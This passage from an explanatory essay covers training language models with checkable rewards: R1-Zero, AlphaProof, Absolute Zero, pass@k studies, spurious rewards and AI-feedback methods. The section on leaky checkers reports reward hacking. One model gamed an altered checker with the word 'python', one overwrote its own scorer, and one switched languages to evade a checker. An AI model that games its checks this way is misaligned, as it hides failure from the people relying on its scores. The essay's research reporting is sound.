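During training, the model's answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. While solving an equation with nested square roots, for example, it stopped to go back over its steps. The researchers hadn't written any examples of this behaviour, and the reward depended only on the result and the format. Training reinforced checking because it made a correct result more likely. Accuracy also jumped when the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer to about 65,000 tokens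 late in training.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Most of the base model's training text was in those two languages, and a reward based only on the final answer does not favor either one. The model was also limited at writing and open-ended questions, and it followed only 46.6% of the prompts correctly on a test of precise instructions. DeepSeek's finished model, R1, was trained further with example answers and reward models. It scored 83.3% on the same test but only about two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME.

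This suggests that a checker can replace human judgement in training a model to answer competition problems correctly, but not in making it pleasant or easy to use. Human comparisons improved much the same qualities in InstructGPT.

### What people still supplied

R1-Zero's training used human labels in the form of answer keys, but no human comparisons. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) lists the reasoning problems DeepSeek collected for reinforcement learning. They include about 26,000 mathematics problems from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

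The format of a question also affects how much a correct answer reveals about the model's reasoning. A model that guesses on a question with four options earns the reward a quarter of the time, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. A guess hardly ever earns the reward when the answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999.

Writing good tests can take as much human work as writing answer keys. For some of the programming problems it used to train R1, DeepSeek couldn't get the original tests from the competition websites, so it had an earlier model write programs that generated new ones. It discarded any test that known correct solutions failed, then kept the tests that caught mistakes in known incorrect solutions.

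The base model's pretraining text also contained many worked human solutions in mathematics and code, which the researchers say let it produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. Some web pages in that text contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, and the researchers acknowledge that the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. OpenAI had trained several of its models with RLHF, so R1-Zero might have benefited from human feedback that DeepSeek never collected.

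Some of R1-Zero's ability may already have been in the base model. The more immediate difficulty for developers who want to do without human comparisons is that this method needs a supply of problems whose answers can be checked.

### Learning from games

In board games, the rules determine who won, and a program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength. AlphaGo initially learned from databases of human games. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how AlphaGo's successors learned through self-play instead. One of them, AlphaZero, used a single design for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and became stronger than the leading specialised program in each.

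AlphaZero learned from game results alone, without human games or human opinions about which positions were good. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, examined 70 million. AlphaZero needed to examine far fewer because its network had learned which moves were worth examining.

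People still gave AlphaZero the rules of each game, including the rule for who wins. In chess, that rule fully defines the players' goal, whereas software tests check only part of what a customer wants from a program.

### Learning from a proof checker

Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, provides a similarly strict check in mathematics. Its kernel, a small core program, verifies that each proof follows from the axioms. Unlike with an answer key, nobody has to know the proof in advance.

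*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used Lean to train AlphaProof. Its 3-billion-parameter network first learned to predict text by training on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. It next learned to imitate about 300,000 individual steps from human-written proofs. It then learned from its own attempts, using a search method similar to AlphaZero's to explore possible proofs.

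AlphaProof lost one point for each step in an attempted proof, which encouraged short proofs. A proof with 10 steps in a row therefore scored −10. If a proof split into separate parts, only the longest part counted, so parts that took three and eight further steps would add −8 to the score rather than −11.

The researchers needed a huge variety of problems because mathematics, unlike chess, has no single starting position from which every other problem arises through play. People had written relatively few problems in Lean, so the researchers trained a language model to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into around 80 million formal statements. Many translations could differ from the original problem without spoiling the training, because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement, and Lean can check the result either way.

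For each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on them before trying again. It solved 33.2% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, with two minutes of computing per problem on one of Google's AI chips. It solved 58.3% with the equivalent of 500 days on one chip per problem, including training on variants.

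At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the competition's hardest. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. It took two to three days on each problem it solved, much longer than the contestants had. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, another language model generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

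AlphaProof learned to find proofs that no person had shown it, using a reward that did not depend on human judgment. But its training started with text and proofs written by people, and nearly all of its problems were adapted from ones people had written.

### A model that writes its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tried to remove the human problem set as well. One model both writes programming problems and solves them, and a Python interpreter marks the answers. Each problem involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. The researchers used three types of problem:

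- Given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output, find an input that would produce it.
- Given several inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program.

Suppose the model writes a program that reverses a list and gives it the input [1, 2, 3]. Python runs the program and returns [3, 2, 1], which becomes the reference answer. Python then runs it again and rejects the problem if the output is different, since a program with random results would have no single right answer. The researchers started the process with one program that returned its input unchanged, though they say the model could have started without it.

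The model earns a reward for setting problems of useful difficulty. The researchers estimate its success rate by having it attempt a new problem several times, then compute:

reward for the problem = 1 − success rate, or 0 if the success rate is 0% or 100%

If the model solves a problem in two of eight attempts, writing that problem earns a reward of 0.75. One success in eight earns 0.875, and no successes earn 0. The formula favours the hardest problems that the model can still sometimes solve. Training on a group of answers is useful at about this difficulty, since a group with identical results provides no signal.

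The researchers applied this to Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a base model with 7 billion parameters and extra training on code. Its average score rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests, although the method trained it only on programs. Its overall average of 50.4% was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. But on mathematics alone, three of the four comparison models trained on human-selected mathematics problems did better.

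The same method raised the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B from an overall average of 39.8% to about 46.8%. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 46.7%. On these tests, training on self-written problems did as much as Qwen's post-training, which was also meant to prepare the model for many other kinds of request.

The gains depended heavily on the pretrained model. Among the coding models, the overall average rose by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B, from a different family, gained only 3.2 points, slightly less than a version trained on human-selected problems. A model needs to write sensible programs before it can set itself useful problems, and these models learned to write programs from human code.

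The "zero data" in the paper's title refers to the training after pretraining. People also chose the three types of problem and the formula for difficulty, and built the Python interpreter. The interpreter provides the correct output for almost any program the model can write, but it can't determine who won an election or whether a medicine works.

### When a checker tests too little

Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list, and tests each attempt on [3, 1, 2], [5] and an empty list. None of these lists contains a repeated number, so a program that sorts the numbers but deletes repeats would pass all three tests, and training would reward it every time.

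A faulty program is less likely to pass when there are more tests. If it fails on 10% of inputs, three randomly chosen tests will all miss the fault about 73% of the time, while 105 tests will all miss it about once in 60,000. But even thousands of tests will miss a fault if none of them includes the kind of input that triggers it. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out more generally that failing such a check is evidence of an error, while passing means only that the check found none of the faults it tests for.

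Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how this affects training. MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and a later project added about 105 more for each. Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 of the problems, in two versions of the experiment that differed only in whether a program had to pass the original tests or the larger set to earn the reward.

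The short tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned the reward under the short tests but failed the larger set, and found that about 48% were definitely wrong. Some of the others failed because of flaws in the larger set. But on new problems, the model trained on the larger set did only 0.20 points better.

The faulty programs did little damage because the model didn't learn to produce more of them. They were as common at the start of training as at the end, and the base model already made the same mistakes. Zhang's experiment lasted only 400 steps and used small models, so it doesn't rule out greater harm from longer training or a more capable model. Even so, a developer who judged progress by the training reward would have overestimated the model.

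In other experiments, models did learn to exploit a checker's mistakes, with much worse results. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers altered a checker for arithmetic problems to accept wrong answers that contained the word "python". The model's accuracy fell from 85.6% with an accurate checker to 0.6% with the altered one, since it could earn the full reward without solving anything. In another study, a small model could overwrite the program that scored it. By the end, 99.9% of its attempts did this and 1.2% solved the problem.

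Random mistakes are usually less harmful. If a checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, the difference between the average rewards of right and wrong answers is:

1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

If a checker accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the difference between the two rates is 0.7. The model learns more slowly but in the right direction, and it stops learning only when the difference reaches zero. Gupta and Joshi report that one model's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even when researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when they reversed none. But another model's performance collapsed when they reversed 30%, so developers can't count on this tolerance. Random mistakes by human raters also tend to do less harm than mistakes the raters share.

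Answer matchers tend to make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct answers. A program that compares text character by character will mark "0.5" wrong if the key has "1/2". In one audit of about 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Models can also learn to work around such errors. When researchers had a checker reject answers in English, a model learned to answer in Chinese.

Even a proof checker can mislead in this way. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. A translation might accidentally include contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. Mistranslations do little harm while AlphaProof is training, but a mathematician who wants to know whether the original theorem is true needs an accurate translation.

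Tests can also be accurate and still leave out much of what people want. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real problems from open-source software projects, and an AI agent solves one if its change passes the project's tests. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the projects' maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing changes from agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR notes that the agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would, so the result doesn't show a fixed limit on their ability.

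Tests from real projects can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so a different but equally good solution may fail. Adding more such tests would not help, and someone would have to decide which differences between solutions matter.

### Tasks without a checker

The quality of a joke, story or tactful email depends on the reader, so a checker has no correct answer to compare it with. Other questions have a right answer, but nobody knows it when the model needs a reward. A business plan, for example, may take years to succeed or fail. An expert can check a proof written in ordinary language but a simple program cannot, so DeepSeek left such proofs out.

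Some checks are too slow to use extensively in training. Guo and colleagues limited reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks for this reason, and R1 improved little on DeepSeek's earlier model on those tasks. They expected faster methods to improve the results. They were less sure about writing, for which they knew of no reliable reward.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the human effort needed to supply answer keys is already a serious obstacle, and that reliable answers will become scarcer as models match or surpass experts. This applies strongly to fields such as medicine and law, and less to work that Lean or Python can check, because no expert has to know the answer first.

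Developers can extend checkers to more subjects by changing the form of the questions. Nemotron-CrossThink, one of the projects that He and colleagues describe, collected questions and answers from the web on subjects including law, physics and social science, and made them multiple-choice so that a program can mark the chosen letter. This doesn't extend checkers to more kinds of work, since choosing the best of four legal arguments is easier than writing one.

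Another approach still uses a written reference answer but doesn't require an exact match. After the model has reasoned about a question, a program computes the probability the model assigns to the reference answer and uses that as the reward. Gupta and Joshi report that on general questions, a version called RLPR scored a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based matcher. The method can still give too little credit to a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference, and someone has to supply the reference answer.

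For tasks with no reference answer, a developer can sometimes check for particular mistakes. For example, a program can reject a holiday itinerary that exceeds the budget or puts the traveller in two cities at once. Rewarding every itinerary that passes would teach the model to avoid those errors, but a program can't tell whether a trip will be enjoyable, so a person would still have to judge that.

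### Ordinary text as an answer key

Some researchers have tried to get rewards from pretraining text. At each position in a document, the model in *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) reasons about the preceding text and then predicts the next token. It earns a reward only if the prediction matches the actual token.

*RLP* (2025) rewards the reasoning for how much it improves the prediction:

reward = log(probability of the actual next token with the reasoning) − log(probability without it)

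The second probability comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts the token without reasoning first. If the probability of the actual token is 25% without reasoning and 50% with it, the reward is 0.69. If reasoning lowers the probability to 10%, the reward is −0.92. The model can therefore learn from helpful reasoning even when its top guess is still wrong.

Neither method needs a person to write questions or mark answers, and both work on any subject that people have written about. For example, working out who had a key to the locked room could help the model predict the murderer's name in a detective story, and doing a calculation could help it predict the result in a textbook.

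But Sutton's objection to text prediction applies here too, because the reward still depends on what somebody wrote. Good reasoning may also add little to the reward where the next token depends mainly on the writer's choice of words. These methods can provide rewards for history, law or medicine, where checkers are scarce, but they reward a model for predicting what people wrote about those subjects, and those people may be wrong.

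## Whether checked rewards teach new abilities or select existing ones

After training with a checker and no human ratings, DeepSeek-R1-Zero solved about five times as many competition problems as before. Training may have taught the model mathematics that the base model couldn't do. Or the base model may already have solved many of those problems occasionally, and training made it succeed more often. Researchers call this second possibility elicitation.

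If checked rewards mostly elicit abilities the model already has, those abilities came from text that people wrote, not from RLHF or the checkers that replaced it. Checkers would then be doing roughly what human comparisons did for GPT-3, which could already explain a program but often didn't. A developer who wanted a more capable model would need better pretraining or a stronger model to copy. If checkers can instead produce new abilities, a model could keep improving after it had learned everything people have written down.

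### Counting successes over many attempts

One way to tell these apart is to give the base model many attempts at each problem. A model's pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves the first on 20% of attempts and the second on 2%, so its pass@1 is 11%. In 256 attempts it is almost certain to solve the first and has a 99.4% chance of solving the second, so its pass@256 is 99.7%. Training then raises its success rate on the first problem to 80% but cuts its rate on the second to 0.1%. Pass@1 rises to 40%, but pass@256 falls to 61% because the model has only a 23% chance of solving the second problem in 256 attempts. The base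 model overtakes the trained one at nine attempts per problem.

In practice, researchers sample n answers to each problem, count the c correct ones, and compute:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. If one of four sampled answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs leave it out, so pass@2 is 50%.

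Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare models before and after training with checked rewards. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, and other Qwen-based models on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models usually overtook them when k, the number of attempts, reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128.

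The trained models solved few problems that their starting models never solved. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved all but one of these.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter base model themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and measured its performance during training. The table shows pass@1, then pass@256, in percent.

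| Stage of training | The 2,000 training problems | New problems from the same collection | MATH-500, an easier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 450 steps | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

After 150 steps, the model had more than doubled its accuracy on a single attempt, and its accuracy at 256 attempts (pass@256) had barely fallen. On MATH-500, its pass@256 rose slightly. The paper's summary, that base models do better when k (the number of attempts) is large, is therefore a little too strong. Of the six training algorithms the researchers compared, three matched or slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on the new problems, and all six beat it on MATH-500. In later steps, accuracy on the training problems rose by another 16 points but accuracy on new problems rose by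 only three, which suggests that the model was mostly learning the training problems themselves.

A different kind of post-training did widen the range of problems a model could solve. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, and it beat its base model at every k. So post-training can add abilities to a small model if a stronger model supplies the examples, but this result doesn't explain where R1 got those abilities.

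### Why training might narrow a model

Programs such as AlphaZero improved far beyond their starting point by trial and reward. Yue and colleagues suggest that language models don't, because there are far more possible answers than moves in a game. A model that tried random text would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining solves this by making sensible answers likely, but the model then rarely tries answers that pretraining made unlikely.

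The model therefore rarely produces a correct answer to a hard problem for training to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new ways of reasoning provide no signal. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the model, which can make a rare but useful approach even rarer.

Reduced variety explains only part of the loss. Yue and colleagues made a trained model's sampling more random until its answers were as varied as the base model's. The trained model then did slightly better but still trailed the base model at large k.

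### Lucky guesses

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time, so a high pass@k could reflect luck.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On school-level word problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, the base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 out of 25. For the AIME, they first removed 12 problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning. Among the hardest of the remaining problems, the base model had a valid solution to five out of six and the trained model to four out of six. Luck doesn't seem to explain most of the base model's successes, although six problems is a very small sample. The programming results are more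 reliable, because guessing rarely produces a program that passes a full set of tests.

A stricter measure would count an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct. Suppose a base model gets the right answer on 2% of attempts but uses sound reasoning to reach it on only 0.2%. Its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 99.4% by the usual measure and 40% by the stricter one. Training that made the reasoning sound would therefore raise the stricter score substantially while barely changing the usual one.

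Researchers disagree about whether rewarding correct final answers also encourages correct reasoning. A 2025 paper by Xumeng Wen and colleagues argues that it does so implicitly. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that such rewards don't ensure that anyone can verify a model's written reasoning, or that the reasoning affects the answer.

A deeper problem with pass@k as a test of ability is that whether a model "can" solve a problem depends on how many attempts it is allowed. Yue and colleagues concede that even random text would contain the solution to any problem if k were astronomically large. Suppose a solution requires five correct decisions, and the base model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. It will find the solution about once in 100,000 attempts, and has a 0.3% chance of finding it in 256. If training raises each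 chance to 90%, the model succeeds on 59% of attempts. It would be accurate to say both that training selected choices the base model sometimes made and that it taught the model to solve the problem.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) takes a similar position. Its subtitle describes what reinforcement learning contributes as "a few decisions the base model would not make".

### Longer training and better-ordered problems

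Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and left open whether much longer training would change the result. ProRL, an earlier paper that *What RL Brings to Reasoning* cites, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what models can solve. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for much longer than the models Yue and colleagues tested, and started from a far larger base model.

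But more training steps alone are not enough. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, pass@256 on new problems fell by more than four points between steps 150 and 450. If longer training helps, it probably also needs many more problems, or some way to keep the model's answers varied. Having the model write 32 answers per problem during training, instead of eight, raised pass@k slightly.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that a curriculum, which usually moves from easier problems to harder ones, can push a model past its base model's limits. If practice on easier problems raises a model's success rate on a hard one from one in 10,000 to one in 50, the model starts to earn rewards on the hard problem. AlphaProof similarly trained on simpler variants of a theorem before returning to the original. The paper also proposes that training has extended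 a model's limits if the model can then solve problems it couldn't solve before with the same large number of attempts.

Even so, the base model matters a great deal. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) treats reasoning mathematically as a series of choices between simple tasks. Suppose a problem takes two steps, and a model that chooses the right first step reaches the correct answer only 5% of the time because it usually gets the second wrong. If a crude shortcut happens to give the correct answer 10% of the time, a checker that tests only final answers will reward the shortcut more often, and training will favour it. The paper proves that training with checkers can fail to teach even very simple combinations of steps when the base model is poor.

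So training with a checker can teach a model new abilities by combining ones it already has, provided that it is already good enough at those. This does more than elicit existing abilities, but it still relies on what the model learned from human text.

### Random and wrong rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025; not the group that introduced GRPO) presents evidence that some gains come only from drawing out abilities the model already has. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with rewards that contained less and less information about the right answer. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

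| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer out of 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| That most common answer, using only questions where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer written inside a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards can't teach a model any mathematics, yet they produced almost three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Other model families didn't show this effect. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved only with informative rewards, and OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved only when correct answers were rewarded. Rewards with no information mostly left these models unchanged or made them worse.

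Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to work through problems by writing Python code, which it has no way to run. Before training, it wrote code in about 65% of its answers. It was right in 60.9% of those answers and 28.0% of the rest. After training with any of the uninformative rewards, it wrote code in about 90% of its answers or more. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* concludes that much of the training's benefit for these models comes from making them write code more often.

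The habit of answering with code can't explain the whole gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, raising the share of answers with code to 90% would have raised the score by eight points, to about 57.6%. Rewarding answers by coin toss raised it by 21 points.

Random rewards push a model in a particular direction, even though they should cancel out on average. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this to a feature of GRPO called clipping, which stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved too far from its old value. Suppose the limit is 20% either way. A token with a probability of 90% is clipped if it falls below 72%, but its upper limit is 108%, so clipping never restricts its rise. A token at 1% can be clipped in both directions, at 0.8% and 1.2%. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does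 most. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are.

Other researchers suspect that the model had seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to such contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that uninformative rewards lead the model to recall memorised answers. The second paper assumes part of what it tries to explain, because it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. But results on newer questions also suggest contamination. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards raised the model's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, written after the model's training data ended, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards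 changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

The starting score may also have been misleadingly low. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt, without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more generally that if reinforcement learning is supposed to improve reasoning, the trained model should at least beat what the base model can do with a few examples in its prompt.

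Checkers are still useful, since rewarding correct answers helped every model family and mattered most on new questions. But a gain on Qwen models alone is weak evidence that a reward works. Shao and colleagues tried two published methods, one that rewards majority answers and one that trains on a single example. On Qwen models, both did about as well as rewarding correct answers, but they often did nothing for other models. The same caution applies to Yue and colleagues' findings, which rely mainly on Qwen models, and to Absolute Zero, which helped Llama much less than Qwen.

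### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof, found by an unreleased model, that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The company also published a version of the proof in Lean. In October it released 372 more results that solve or make substantial progress on open problems. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* later reported results on the Kakeya conjecture in geometry, the Exponential Time Hypothesis in computer science, and quantum field theory.

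Nobody had written these proofs before, so the model can't have remembered them. They show that a language model can do mathematics beyond the human record, which the experiments on school competitions couldn't show. But the model still drew on human work. A committee of physicists (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenAI's construction of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes one of the fundamental forces. They report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the proof rests on earlier work it doesn't properly credit. They also found that OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish the announced result, so they had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed.

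The proofs don't show how the model became able to find them. Extensive search may account for some of the success. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours. They produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem, according to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. If each attempt took 20,000 tokens, that would allow 6.5 million attempts, and a model with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt would almost certainly succeed at least once. The agents also exchanged 2.7 million messages, so they could build on each other's partial results.

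Search on that scale doesn't explain the October results. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all of them came from a single agent given a single prompt. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A model that solves hundreds of open problems with so little computation must have become much better at mathematics during training.

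OpenAI has disclosed little about where the improvement came from. Its October release includes estimates of the computing used, statistics on the problems attempted and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but does not describe the training. The improvement could have come from larger or better pretraining, from rewards computed by Lean, from other models that graded proofs in ordinary language, or from a mix of these. For Navier–Stokes, the agents reached their solution first, and GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and checking it. So Lean apparently confirmed the proof without guiding the search for it, but OpenAI might still have used Lean in training.

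People's work may also have contributed more directly. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on their Codex sessions and says he got no answer. OpenAI later said that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem and that the two proofs differ significantly. It also said it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Such data would differ from the human feedback used in RLHF because it would record how experts solve a problem, not just which answers they prefer.

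Google DeepMind disclosed much more about AlphaProof's training, but it tested AlphaProof on Olympiad problems, which the people who set them had already solved. To find out whether training with a checker can take a language model beyond human mathematics, researchers would need to give the base model and the trained version the same open problems and the same number of attempts.

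## Rewards given by a second model following written instructions

A language model can at least judge answers to tasks that no checker can score, such as writing a tactful reply. In AI feedback, people write down what they want and a second model judges answers by those instructions, replacing human comparisons. People still exercise judgement, but mostly on the instructions rather than on each answer.

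### From an instruction to a reward

The usual procedure follows RLHF closely. Developers show the judging model a request, two answers and an instruction such as "choose the less harmful response", and ask it to reply 1 or 2. The judge's probabilities for those two tokens become the label. If the judge gives the first answer 60%, developers can train the reward model to predict 60%, which preserves some information about how close the choice was. They then use the reward model to train the language model, as in RLHF.

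Developers can also skip the reward model and have the judge grade every answer during training. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) asked the judge for a grade from 1 to 10 and averaged the possible grades, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. A judge that gives 7 a probability of 50%, 8 a probability of 30% and 9 a probability of 20% produces a grade of 7.7. Direct grading avoids relying on a reward model that has seen only answers from an earlier version of the model being trained, but the judge has to read every answer.

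### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues introduced AI feedback at Anthropic. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels of harm, so they wrote a "constitution" of 16 principles, which they say they chose in a fairly ad hoc way.

The researchers began with a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then had the model criticise its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. In the new answer, the model called the hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. After four rounds for each prompt, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model to imitate the rewritten answers. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and leaving them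 out made little difference for large models.

The resulting model then wrote pairs of answers, and a judge model chose the less harmful one in each pair, which produced 182,831 comparisons. The researchers trained one reward model on these and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so people still supplied about 43% of the total.

Crowdworkers found the final models less harmful than models trained on human feedback, at a given level of helpfulness. But the test favoured the new method, because the researchers had changed their standard for a good reply since Anthropic collected the human comparisons of harm. In those comparisons, crowdworkers had often rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the test, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer replies that explained the objection.

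This shows an advantage of written principles, which developers can change without collecting new labels. It doesn't show that the judge's choices were better than people's. Bai and colleagues also rewrote some of their principles to discourage overreaction, after models trained too much added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocative prompts. The change seemed to help.

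### AI labels and human labels on the same answers

Lee and colleagues at Google made a fairer comparison. They had a large model, PaLM 2 L, label pairs of answers that people had already compared. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on PaLM 2 L's labels, used each to train a small language model, and asked people to judge the results.

| What people judged | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
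|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Summaries, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Helpful dialogue, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless replies (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the model trained with AI labels about as often as the one trained with human labels, both for summaries and for helpful dialogue. Both kinds of training made summaries over 20% longer, which accounted for much of their improvement. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining AI and human labels gave no improvement over human labels alone.

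The judge agreed with human labels on 78% of the summary pairs, while human labellers agree with each other on 73% to 77%. The comparison favours the judge, because the researchers measured its agreement only on pairs where the human labeller was confident. The reward model trained on AI labels predicted people's choices 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels. The lower accuracy didn't make the final summaries worse, perhaps because many of the judge's mistakes were random.

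A model can improve from its own grades, so the judge doesn't have to be a stronger model. In one dialogue experiment, the judge was an exact copy of the model before training, and people preferred the trained model's replies 66% of the time. This probably works because recognising a better answer is easier for a model than writing one, as it is for people.

### One model as writer and judge

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) repeated this kind of training in rounds so that the judge could improve along with the writer. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 example answers written by people and 1,630 examples of grading. A model wrote the grading examples, and the researchers kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as people had.

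In each round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer out of five. The researchers paired the best answer with the worst and used direct preference optimisation to train the next version. GPT-4 chose the first version's answers over GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9% of the time, the second version's 15.4% of the time and the third version's 20.4% of the time.

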